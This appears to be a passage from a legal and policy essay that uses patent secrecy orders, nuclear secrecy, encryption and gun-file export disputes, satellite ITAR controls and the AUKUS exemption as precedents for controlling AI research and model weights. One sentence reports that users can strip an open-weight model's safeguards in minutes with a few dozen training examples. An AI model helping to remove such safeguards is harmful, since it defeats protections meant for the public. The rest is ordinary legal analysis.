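The figures for 2025 are less certain. They come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that must have been updated after its stated date, and the total and the number of private inventors also appear in the video *Your patent sucks*. But the 2025 total equals the 2024 total plus the new orders minus the rescinded ones. Squires (2026), the Patent Office's director, reported about 475,000 applications in 2025, so agencies imposed roughly one order for every 4,700 applications.

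Most of these orders restrict work that the government paid for, which FAS describes as the government "silencing itself". The orders on private inventors ("John Doe" orders) are closer to what happened to Morland. FAS (2013) thought inventors could challenge them under the First Amendment but knew of no one who had. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, brought such a challenge in 2014. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before a judge ruled, so this power's constitutionality is also untested.

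Inventors who seek compensation for a secrecy order usually struggle to prove a loss, because the order stops them from finding the customers and investors who would show what the invention was worth. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the court accepted that lost financing and licences could support a claim, but the inventor recovered nothing after trial because his evidence was speculative.

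An AI company could receive a secrecy order on a patent application for a training method. But the order depends on the application, so a company that keeps its method as a trade secret or publishes it without seeking a patent avoids the Patent Office's screening.

### Proposals to restrict AI research itself

Some people who fear advanced AI want governments to control research before it produces a dangerous system. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation. Its staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China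 that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its appendix, which contains the draft text, cites the ITAR and deemed exports as precedents.

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and would require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, each took several times more computing than the ban would allow. To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

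Limits on computing alone would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to detect banned research. The rest of machine learning would stay legal, at least at first.

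The treaty goes further than the precedents because it would stop the research for everyone, including governments. The deemed-export rules let an American laboratory do any research it likes, but require a licence before it shares controlled results with foreign staff. The Restricted Data rules stop people from disclosing weapon designs, while government laboratories continue to improve them. Existing law supports a government's power to restrict knowledge because of its subject, but offers much less support for forbidding people to seek that knowledge.

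The argument for the treaty has the same form as Warren's. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that no government would accept such odds in any other field. Unlike Warren, they give a probability, but it comes from surveys and individual judgements and cannot be checked against past cases. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

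### What the weapon design would be

A law modelled on Restricted Data would have to define which AI information is secret from its creation. For nuclear weapons, Congress could name the object and cover "all data concerning" its design. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so officials would have to judge each piece of research by where it might lead. In Roth's case, the judges looked to the project's final objective, which the Air Force had written into the contract. A company developing a faster way to train a chatbot has no such document, and the same method might be useful both for translation and for building the superintelligence that the law was meant to prevent.

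Model weights are a weaker candidate for this treatment than they appear, because they are closer to the bomb than to its design. Someone who steals a weapon design still has to make the plutonium and build the weapon, whereas someone who steals weights can run the model on rented chips the same day. Weights are also easier to define, since they are a particular file that a particular company made. The law can therefore treat them as a controlled item, as the Commerce Department did in 2025, without a doctrine about ideas.

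The closer parallel to Morland's article is the training recipe, the combination of algorithms, data and settings that a developer has found to work. A recipe is of little use without thousands of chips, just as his article was of little use without an industry to build the weapon. But it could save a company that has the chips months of failed experiments. Warren's reasoning would apply fairly well to a leaked recipe from a leading laboratory, but poorly to a university paper, because the general methods have been public for years and any single paper adds little to them.

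Officials can control nuclear secrets partly because the government is the only lawful customer for a nuclear weapon. Nearly everyone who designs one works for the government or its contractors and holds a security clearance, so the law rarely has to deal with an outsider like Morland. Almost everyone in AI works outside such a system, and private companies pay for the research and earn their money by selling the results, often abroad. If their training recipes became secret by law, every engineer working on them would need a clearance, which the government normally gives only to citizens, so the leading laboratories would immediately lose many of their researchers.

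However, the 1954 Act opened reactor technology to private companies, and officials declassified much of what those companies needed while keeping weapon designs secret. AI companies already keep their best methods from competitors, so a secrecy law would change less for the public than for the companies, which would lose the right to decide what to publish and whom to hire.

Secrecy is also worth less if rivals can soon make the same discoveries. Warren could point to 26 years in which only five countries had built a hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped its own AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secrecy law is milder than a full stop, but it too would leave Chinese researchers free to make their own discoveries. The institute therefore proposes a treaty with China instead of an American law.

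## Encryption software and gun files as controlled code

The government can keep nuclear weapon designs secret partly because few people outside its laboratories can produce them. Encryption software was much harder to control, because a competent programmer could write it from published mathematics. The State Department still treated it as a munition until 1996, and in 2013 it applied the same rules to computer files for printing a plastic pistol. In both disputes, the government wanted people to get permission before posting code on the internet. These disputes are therefore the closest precedents for open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download.

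### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were armies, diplomats and spies. The State Department put encryption hardware and software on the Munitions List and consulted the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, about export licences. By the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption too.

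Officials compromised by limiting the length of keys in exported software. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a large organisation to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many. From 1992 companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the export version's encryption in eight days, mostly on idle workstations. Less than two years later a Berkeley graduate student broke a 40-bit key in under four hours.

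In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. His order justified continued control of the software by its "functional capacity" rather than by any information it might convey, and government lawyers relied on that distinction for years afterwards. Strong encryption stayed restricted. Commerce allowed companies to export encryption with 56-bit keys for two years, but only if they promised to build systems that let the authorities recover a customer's key. It dropped that condition in 1998. The same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

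In January 2000 Commerce lifted most of the remaining limits. Companies could export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they told the government where to find it. Since 2021 Commerce has required that notice only for non-standard cryptography. The 2000 changes kept controls on some sales to foreign governments and on exports to embargoed countries.

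### The book and the diskette

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, which prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified the diskette as a defence article. It reasoned that each program on the diskette had its own file and was ready to compile, whereas a reader of the book would first have to type in the code.

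Karn sued and lost in March 1996, when Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington held that the courts could not review the department's decision to put the diskette on the Munitions List. Richey assumed that source code was speech, but found that the government was restricting the diskette because it made encryption easier for foreigners to use, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. He therefore applied only a moderately demanding test, which the restriction passed. The appeals court never ruled on that reasoning. In 1997 it sent the case back to the trial court because Commerce had taken over the controls.

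The distinction between printed and electronic code seems absurd if the concern is information, since both held the same text. It makes more sense if the concern is effort, because typing in hundreds of lines without a mistake takes time and some skill, but that effort was too small to be a real barrier. In 1997 the company behind PGP, a free program for encrypting email, legally exported its source code in printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and compiled a working program.

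### Two professors and a DVD

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a mathematics student at Berkeley. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the academic paper describing it. A trial judge held that both were speech, and thought machine-readable object code was too.

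In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one, but limited its decision to source code. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work, much as economists use graphs. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool" and said its purpose was to encrypt messages, even if academics sometimes showed it to one another.

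The majority also objected to the licensing system because officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, no firm deadline applied once an application reached the President, and applicants could not get proper review in court. But the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let Bernstein post his code. Lawyers still cite the opinion, although it has no legal force.

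Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected his source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. That ruling still stands, but the court did not decide whether the export rules, which Commerce had just rewritten, violated the First Amendment. It told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a restriction serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary.

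In the copyright case *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a restriction on code passed that test. Film studios had sued a man who posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that programmers can communicate with each other in source code and even object code. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because the ban applied to what the code made a computer do. The slogan "code is speech" comes largely from these cases, but none of them produced a binding appellate decision striking down an export control.

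### A pistol that anyone could download

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. Within days the State Department wrote to the company that the files might be technical data. It told the company to take ten sets of files down and ask for a commodity jurisdiction ruling on whether the Munitions List covered them. Wilson complied, but by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times. The department answered about two years later, concluding that some of the files were technical data and that the company needed approval to post them.

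The company sued in 2015 with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused 2–1 to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It reasoned that wrongly keeping them offline would cause the company a temporary loss, while wrongly letting them be posted would make them available abroad permanently. Judge Warren had weighed the risks the same way in the *Progressive* case. This reasoning depends on the information not having spread already, but tens of thousands of people already had the Liberator files.

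In June 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the company publish the files, to propose moving most ordinary guns off the Munitions List, and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, arguing that untraceable plastic guns would endanger their residents. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the release on 31 July, but the company had put some files online a few days earlier. In November 2019 he ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not explained why files it had called dangerous for five years were now harmless.

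In January 2020 the State Department and the Commerce Department announced that most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms would move to the Commerce list, along with the related technical data. More than twenty states sued, and a second Seattle judge temporarily kept the printable files on the Munitions List. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions, and the files moved to the Commerce list.

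### A file that stays controlled after posting

Without a special rule, this transfer would have ended export controls on the files, because Wilson could have taken them out of the EAR by posting the Liberator again. Commerce prevented this with 15 CFR 734.7(c), a paragraph in its definition of published information.

The paragraph applies only to files containing software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself. Someone must also have posted the file on the internet in an electronic format, and it must be ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that can make the part. Such a file remains subject to the EAR however many people already have it, and sending it abroad generally requires a licence for every country except Canada.

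The definition does not cover a photograph of the Liberator, a repair manual, an essay on its design, or a design file that still needs substantial conversion before a printer can use it, so all of these can go online freely. Commerce in effect repeated the distinction between Karn's book and his diskette, but this time it wrote the reason into the rule. The rule also lets Americans share the controlled files with one another, so long as foreign persons do not receive them. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to people outside the United States.

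### The New Jersey ruling of 2026

New Jersey tried to stop the files from spreading within the United States. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, and the company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November the state made it a crime to distribute digital models that can program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in New Jersey except licensed gun manufacturers. The company argued that this violated the First Amendment. After years of argument over whether Texas or New Jersey judges should hear the case, the Third Circuit rejected the challenge on 12 February 2026.

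In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not "purely functional code". She rejected the comparison with a musical score because nobody can use a score for something unrelated to expression, whereas code can run a machine. She added that code is not covered merely because it could teach a reader something, citing the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to rob one.

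Under her test, a person who claims protection must show how the code communicates ideas in the particular use that the law restricts. Judges consider whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is sending it to whom, its purpose and what it conveys. Defense Distributed had said only that its files had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. It had not explained which files could go into a printer or what ideas they expressed, and it had declined the trial court's invitation to add those details. The panel therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether a printable gun file is speech.

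The company also complained that the law was too vague, because a file that is useless to one programmer might be useful to another. Krause answered that the law named a type of file and a specific function, and that a jury could decide whether a given file performed that function, whatever other uses it might have.

Bloomberg Law, in *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), thought the Third Circuit's ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, because the court accepted that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) called the ruling "a New Test and a New Obstacle" for the company in the case. The court refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026).

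In August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argues in its petition that the appeals courts now disagree about whether the First Amendment covers any code that communicates something or only code with further signs of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey first declined to respond. The Court then asked it to, and the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November (Supreme Court, *No. 26-184*, 2026).

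### Are model weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks that model weights are almost always functional rather than expressive. He points out that anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert cannot interpret its weights, which are a list of numbers, without running the model or analysing it with computers. People load weights onto a machine, which acts on them, and do not use them to communicate with each other.

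Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that weights are data representing a huge body of human writing, rather than instructions, which are in the algorithms. Developers choose that writing, and the Supreme Court said in a 2024 case about social media that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive. He considers it irrelevant that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read a digital photograph without software either. He concludes that laws restricting language models must face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a restriction to be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

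The photograph is a poor comparison because software turns an image file back into the picture the photographer took, while a model produces sentences its developer never chose or saw. The argument from selection is better. As Paradis says, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and a law banning one of them would obviously be about opinions. However, an official who restricts a model because it can find flaws in banking software is not objecting to the developer's choice of texts. Paradis also limits his claim to language models. A model trained on protein structures, which might help someone design a toxin, would get only whatever protection scientific data receive.

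An article in Lawfare takes a position between these two. It describes general AI systems as tools for composing or refining expression, which get some protection, though less than speech itself. According to the article, a court would probably strike down a law that forbade AI systems to criticise the government.

Under Krause's test, whether model weights count as speech depends on who releases them and why. A university researcher might publish a small model's weights so that other scientists can check her claim about how it stores facts. They would examine the weights as evidence for an argument, much as cryptographers examined Snuffle. A company that releases a large model for businesses to run on their own servers has a much weaker case, because its customers want the model to perform tasks. The company's accompanying research paper is certainly speech, and its training code probably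 is. The company might do better in the Second Circuit, which has accepted that even object code can convey ideas between programmers, than in the Third Circuit.

Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. First, restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model to express themselves, just as a ban on selling video games would violate players' rights. He thought this mattered little in 2024 because most people used models through the cloud, but it matters more now that many people run models themselves. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes open-weight models as surging in popularity in the United States and elsewhere. Second, someone might publish weights as a protest, although Rozenshtein thinks the government could usually still restrict that under intermediate scrutiny.

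### What a licence for weights would need

Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This makes sense even for an official who agrees with Rozenshtein. If the government relied on his view and the Supreme Court rejected it, a licensing system without those protections could collapse all at once, after companies had already published what they wanted.

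The precedents show fairly clearly what those protections would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to prove its case there. Applied to weights, this means a published test for which models need a licence, a short deadline, and a prompt hearing at which the government bears the burden of proof. For example, a company can check before release whether a model can complete a named set of cyberattack tasks without human help. The Bernstein panel rejected the sort of standard that asks only whether a release is "contrary to national security". An is-informed letter would be especially hard to defend because it has no public criteria.

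Commerce could publish criteria and deadlines on its own authority. Congress would probably have to provide for proper court review, because ECRA exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

Under either intermediate or strict scrutiny, the government would also have to show that the restriction achieves something. A judge could ask why an American company should need permission to publish a model when a Chinese model of similar ability is available to anyone.

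### Could Commerce write the gun-file rule for weights?

Commerce left published weights outside its rules in the 2025 control. It could easily draft the reverse by adding a paragraph to the definition of published information, for example one that keeps weights above some threshold subject to the EAR even after someone has posted them.

A threshold for controlling model weights is hard to choose. Asking whether a file is ready for the machine separates dangerous gun files from harmless ones, because a file that is ready to print a gun receiver produces one. The same test would cover nearly all published weights, including those of a model that sorts holiday photographs, because they are ready to run. Commerce would need to define the danger another way, by the computing used in training or by performance on tests. Krause's reasoning about vagueness would help Commerce, since a law can single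 out one function of a file that has many other uses. But her ruling does not settle whether restricting a general model's many lawful uses would go further than necessary.

A rule limited to specialised models would be closer to the gun files and easier to defend. Commerce could, for example, cover weights trained specifically to design toxins and leave general models alone. The rule would then miss a general model that happens to be good at designing toxins, which is what worries people most about the leading systems.

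Such a rule could also affect foreign models, because the EAR apply to items in the United States wherever they were made. If weights lost the exclusion for published information, an American website might need a licence to let someone in Brazil download a Chinese model, even though that person could get it from a Chinese website without a licence. To avoid this, Commerce would have to exempt foreign weights, and the rule would then bind only American developers.

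### Why encryption escaped control

Encryption controls failed because foreigners could make the product, copies were free, and American companies badly wanted to sell it. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and customs officials investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for three years before dropping the case. Software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers because of a restriction that any determined spy could avoid.

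Because of the controls, most foreign users of American browsers had weak encryption for much of the 1990s, which presumably made eavesdropping easier. The controls also did unintended damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites, including some run by the US government, still accepted the old export-strength keys, so attackers could trick a modern browser into using them.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Printable gun files | Open-weight AI models |
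|---|---|---|---|
| Can a skilled person recreate it without a copy? | Yes, from published mathematics | Yes, with design software | Not a leading model, which takes thousands of chips to train |
| What does a user need? | An ordinary computer | A 3D printer | Anything from a laptop to racks of AI chips |
| Who wanted it released? | Most of the software industry and its customers | A small company and gun-rights groups | Many users and some developers, while others keep their best weights private |

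Model weights are already available from foreign suppliers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. An American licence requirement could not stop its release. Just Security published an argument that export controls can still delay rivals in fields such as chipmaking equipment, but cannot decide who leads in AI while open-weight models spread and developers everywhere adapt them.

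Once a model's weights are published, they are as easy to copy as encryption software was. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control at publication. They also lose control of the model's safeguards, which a user can remove in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to UK AI Security Institute findings cited by Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes therefore doubts that any one country can contain open weights, and expects restrictions to push users towards foreign suppliers and unmonitored copies.

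Demand also comes from governments and companies that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, downloading a smaller model and adapting it on ordinary servers may be the only way to have one under local control. Some large American companies want to meet that demand. In an August 2026 letter supporting open weights, Microsoft (2026) argued that American leadership depends on "a strong, open ecosystem" rather than on a single leading model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the computing that customers would use to run such models.

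Developers can contain closed weights, which was impossible for encryption algorithms. A programmer in Oslo could write strong encryption after reading a textbook, but nobody can reproduce a leading model's weights from the paper about it. Scanning them from printed pages, as European volunteers did with PGP, would also be impractical, because a model with 100 billion weights would fill 20 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page. A developer that keeps its weights on guarded servers can therefore contain them, at least until someone steals them or a rival trains an equally good model.

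Regulators can also control AI through hardware, which they could not do with encryption. Any office computer could run PGP, while the largest models need expensive chips that come from a few suppliers. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints. Gomes would build safeguards into the chips that could confirm what software is running and keep records of training. These safeguards would do little about small models, which already run on consumer machines, and older chips without them would stay in use for years.

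Timing matters more for model weights than it did for encryption, because a model loses its lead quickly. If Kimi K3's rating is fair, a licence requirement that blocked publication of the best American models of early 2026 would have denied foreign users that level of ability for roughly half a year. The delay could be useful if banks and hospitals used it to fix the flaws that such a model can find. Encryption officials had no comparable use for a delay, because they wanted foreign messages to remain readable indefinitely.

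## Commercial satellites and the AUKUS exemption

American controls on encryption failed partly because a good programmer anywhere could write the same software. Large communications satellites were much harder to copy, and in the mid-1990s American companies built most of those sold commercially. Congress put these satellites under the ITAR in 1999, and a European manufacturer responded by designing one without controlled American parts. Control of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department in 2014. In 2024 the State Department dropped the licence requirement for much of US defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom.

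### Launch failures in China

In the 1990s American satellite makers often hired Chinese rockets because they were cheap. A Long March rocket carrying a Hughes satellite exploded in January 1995, and another carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after lift-off in February 1996. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more launches, so American engineers reviewed the Chinese investigations. Loral's review committee sent its report to China without a State Department licence. Hughes had cleared its findings with a Commerce Department official.

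Space rockets and ballistic missiles have much in common, and a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that the advice could help China build more reliable missiles. In 2002, Loral agreed to pay $20 million to settle civil charges. In 2003, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

By then Congress had already passed a 1998 law that returned commercial satellites to the Munitions List from March 1999, reversing President Clinton's 1996 decision to move them to Commerce's list. The remedy was odd because China had gained from the engineers' advice, while the satellites themselves were supposed to stay under American guard until launch. The law put the hardware under State Department control for every destination, so an operator in Norway or Germany needed approval to buy an ordinary television satellite.

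The ITAR also have no equivalent of the EAR's 25 per cent threshold for American parts, so a French-built satellite with a single controlled American component needed American permission before it could be sent to its buyer or launch site. Because Congress had named satellites in a statute, the State Department could not take them off the list when the technology became ordinary.

### How much business the rules cost

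The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, published the most alarming figures. It reported in 2012 that the American share of world satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. It also estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009. The Economist reported another widely quoted estimate in 2008, that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 to 50 per cent after the rules changed. The two falls in share are not directly comparable, because the first is in exports and the second is in manufacturing.

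Government surveys found smaller losses than the trade association's total, which works out at about $2 billion a year. In a survey published by the Commerce Department and the Air Force in 2007, space companies blamed the ITAR for about $2.4 billion in lost foreign sales over the four years to 2006, or about $600 million a year. A later Commerce survey put the sales lost to export controls between 2009 and 2012 at roughly $1 billion to $2 billion. Most of the companies surveyed wanted looser rules, so they had little reason to understate their losses, but they could not count foreign buyers who never asked for a quote.

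The larger estimates are hard to defend as measures of the rules' effect. The mid-1990s were a boom, and a share measured from 1995 starts near its peak. The telecoms crash then cut orders as the new rules took effect, and European manufacturers were improving in any case. The market is also small. If operators order twenty large satellites in a year, each order accounts for five percentage points of market share.

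The best evidence that the rules drove away some customers is the "ITAR-free" version of the Spacebus satellite, which Alcatel's space business, now part of the Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space, designed to avoid them. It appealed to customers mainly because they could launch it on a Chinese rocket, which American rules prevented for any satellite with ITAR parts. Long March rockets launched Chinasat 6B for a Chinese operator in 2007 and another of these satellites for Paris-based Eutelsat in 2011.

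The European satellites built to avoid the ITAR turned out not to be entirely free of it. After several were in orbit, American officials questioned whether some of the American electronics in them were uncontrolled, and Thales Alenia gave up the product in 2013. That year Aeroflex, an American electronics maker, agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports that included radiation-resistant parts.

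In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to Commerce Department control without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress restored the President's power to move them, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. The law still barred exporting the satellites to China or launching them there. The State Department kept control of the more sensitive satellites, including those that photograph the Earth through a telescope with an opening wider than 35 centimetres, a limit it raised to 50 centimetres in 2017.

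The satellites that moved to Commerce control went into a new group of entries, known as 9x515, and exporters could often send them to close allies without an individual licence. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened controls further for Australia and the United Kingdom by removing list-based licence requirements and widening the available licence exceptions.

### How companies share defence know-how abroad

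An American company that wants to work with a foreign partner on a defence article usually needs a contract approved by the State Department, as well as a licence to ship any parts. If the company's engineers will explain designs, answer questions or train the partner's staff, the contract is a technical assistance agreement. If the partner will also make the article, it is a manufacturing licence agreement. Neither can take effect until the department approves it.

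Suppose a company in Ohio wants a firm in Bristol to repair the flight controls of its military drone. Their agreement must describe the drone, the data and assistance the Bristol firm will receive, and the countries where the work will happen. It must also include clauses prescribed by the ITAR, one of which bars the Bristol firm from passing the data, or anything made from them, to another foreign person unless the agreement allows it or the State Department consents. If the firm later wants to bring in a German subcontractor, the Ohio company will normally have to amend the agreement first. A manufacturing agreement also requires yearly reports of what the foreign partner has sold.

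This lets officials see the whole relationship before any data is transferred, but it also slows ordinary business. While satellites were on the Munitions List, a manufacturer might need an agreement before discussing technical details with a foreign customer or its insurer, and engineers needed a separate licence to help investigate a failed launch. The State Department handled about 25,000 ITAR licences worth roughly $200 billion in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*.

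### The exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its best-known project will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A second strand covers joint work on advanced military technology, which would have been much slower if every exchange of data had needed a licence.

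Earlier attempts to spare close allies from licensing had mixed results. Trade treaties with the United Kingdom and Australia came into force in 2012 and 2013, but they excluded many items and covered even fewer after the government moved some items to Commerce Department control. Canada's exemption is much older. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) reports that the State Department narrowed it in 1999 because of unauthorised exports and re-exports, then widened it in 2001 after Canada tightened its own controls.

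Congress used the same bargain for AUKUS. A law passed in December 2023 required the President to exempt Australia or the United Kingdom once he had certified that the country's export controls met American standards. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that both qualified, and the exemption, section 126.7 of the ITAR, took effect on 1 September.

Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom*, a transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

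- It goes to, or takes place within, the territory of the three countries.
- Every party is a national government body of one of the three countries, an eligible American company registered with the State Department, or an Australian or British "Authorized User".
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The value is below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress, and the transfer does not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.
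- The sender includes the standard notice that American law restricts where the item can go next.

The exemption covers defence services as well as articles and data, so it can replace a technical assistance agreement. It can also cover classified material if the companies meet the usual security rules.

American companies need only be registered and eligible, but Australian and British companies must apply to their own governments, agree to compliance terms and wait for approval. An Australian company can choose between two levels of access. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access Types* (2024), "partial" access gives it exemptions from Australian export law only, while "full" access adds the American exemption.

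The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* lists items that the exemption does not cover, whoever the parties are. They include many items that fall under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement to limit the spread of missiles and large drones, as well as some anti-tampering and submarine technology. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a statement carried by WTTL that the list should have only "a handful of items."

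Companies using an exemption must also keep records that let officials reconstruct the transfer, since nobody reviewed it beforehand. The ITAR require these records to describe the item and identify the recipient, the date, the stated use and the person responsible.

For the drone repairs in Bristol, the Ohio company would check that the Bristol firm was an Authorized User, that the flight controls were not excluded as missile technology, and that the value was low enough. It could then send the drawings and record the transfer. The German subcontractor would still need the State Department's approval.

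### What the exemption has changed so far

More than 700 Australian and British entities had become Authorized Users by the end of 2025, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2025). An earlier count in Airforce Technology listed 344 approved Australian entities and 98 approved British ones, with another 171 British entities waiting. Authorized Users may use the exemption, but these figures don't measure how much they send under it.

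The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom and found that the list of excluded technologies would have made about 18 per cent of them ineligible for the exemption. Those requests took an average of 16.6 days to process. Most of the requests were therefore in the licensing system for other reasons. Some transfers must have been too valuable, or involved a company that had not been vetted. The department gave no dates for the three months, but if they came after the exemption began, some companies were probably applying out of habit.

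Officials seem to have thought companies were applying for licences they did not need. In February 2026 the American and Australian governments exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", in the words of the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). The letters did not change the law. Many compliance officers will still prefer to apply for a licence when unsure, because an unnecessary application loses only time, whereas a company that wrongly uses an exemption has made an unlicensed export.

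The exemption also covers only part of the defence trade between the allies. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of American defence trade with Australia took place through sales between governments, to which the ITAR do not apply. The department told the Congressional Research Service (2026) in January 2026 that it was not changing the process for such sales to Australia or the United Kingdom.

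The exemption also has not removed the conflict with anti-discrimination law that Australian employers face when they ask staff about nationality, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defence Industry Recruitment In Australia* (2026) warns.

The one substantial addition in the final rule of December 2025 lets companies supporting the three countries' armed forces move items without a new licence when those forces are deployed elsewhere, provided that the items were first exported under a licence or other approval. The United Kingdom made a similar change to its own general licence in April 2026, according to the UK government's *Open general licence (AUKUS nations)* (2024). The State Department refused requests to add Canada to the exemption because Congress had not included it.

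The department now plans a simpler arrangement for other allies, a general licence that would approve specified items in advance for a small group of trusted governments. The plan is one result of a 90-day review of the ITAR that it finished in October 2026. It also wants to decide ordinary applications within 50 days where practicable, ten fewer than its existing target. In *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*, Brunnstrom (2026) reported that Fleet White, an assistant secretary of state, hoped in early December to proceed "in the next month or so". White named South Korea as a possible beneficiary and compared the plan to an early stage of the AUKUS exemption.

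### Trusting countries or trusting companies

Regulators who license AI models would have to decide whom to exempt. The 2025 control on model weights exempted a list of favoured countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that rule, and formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

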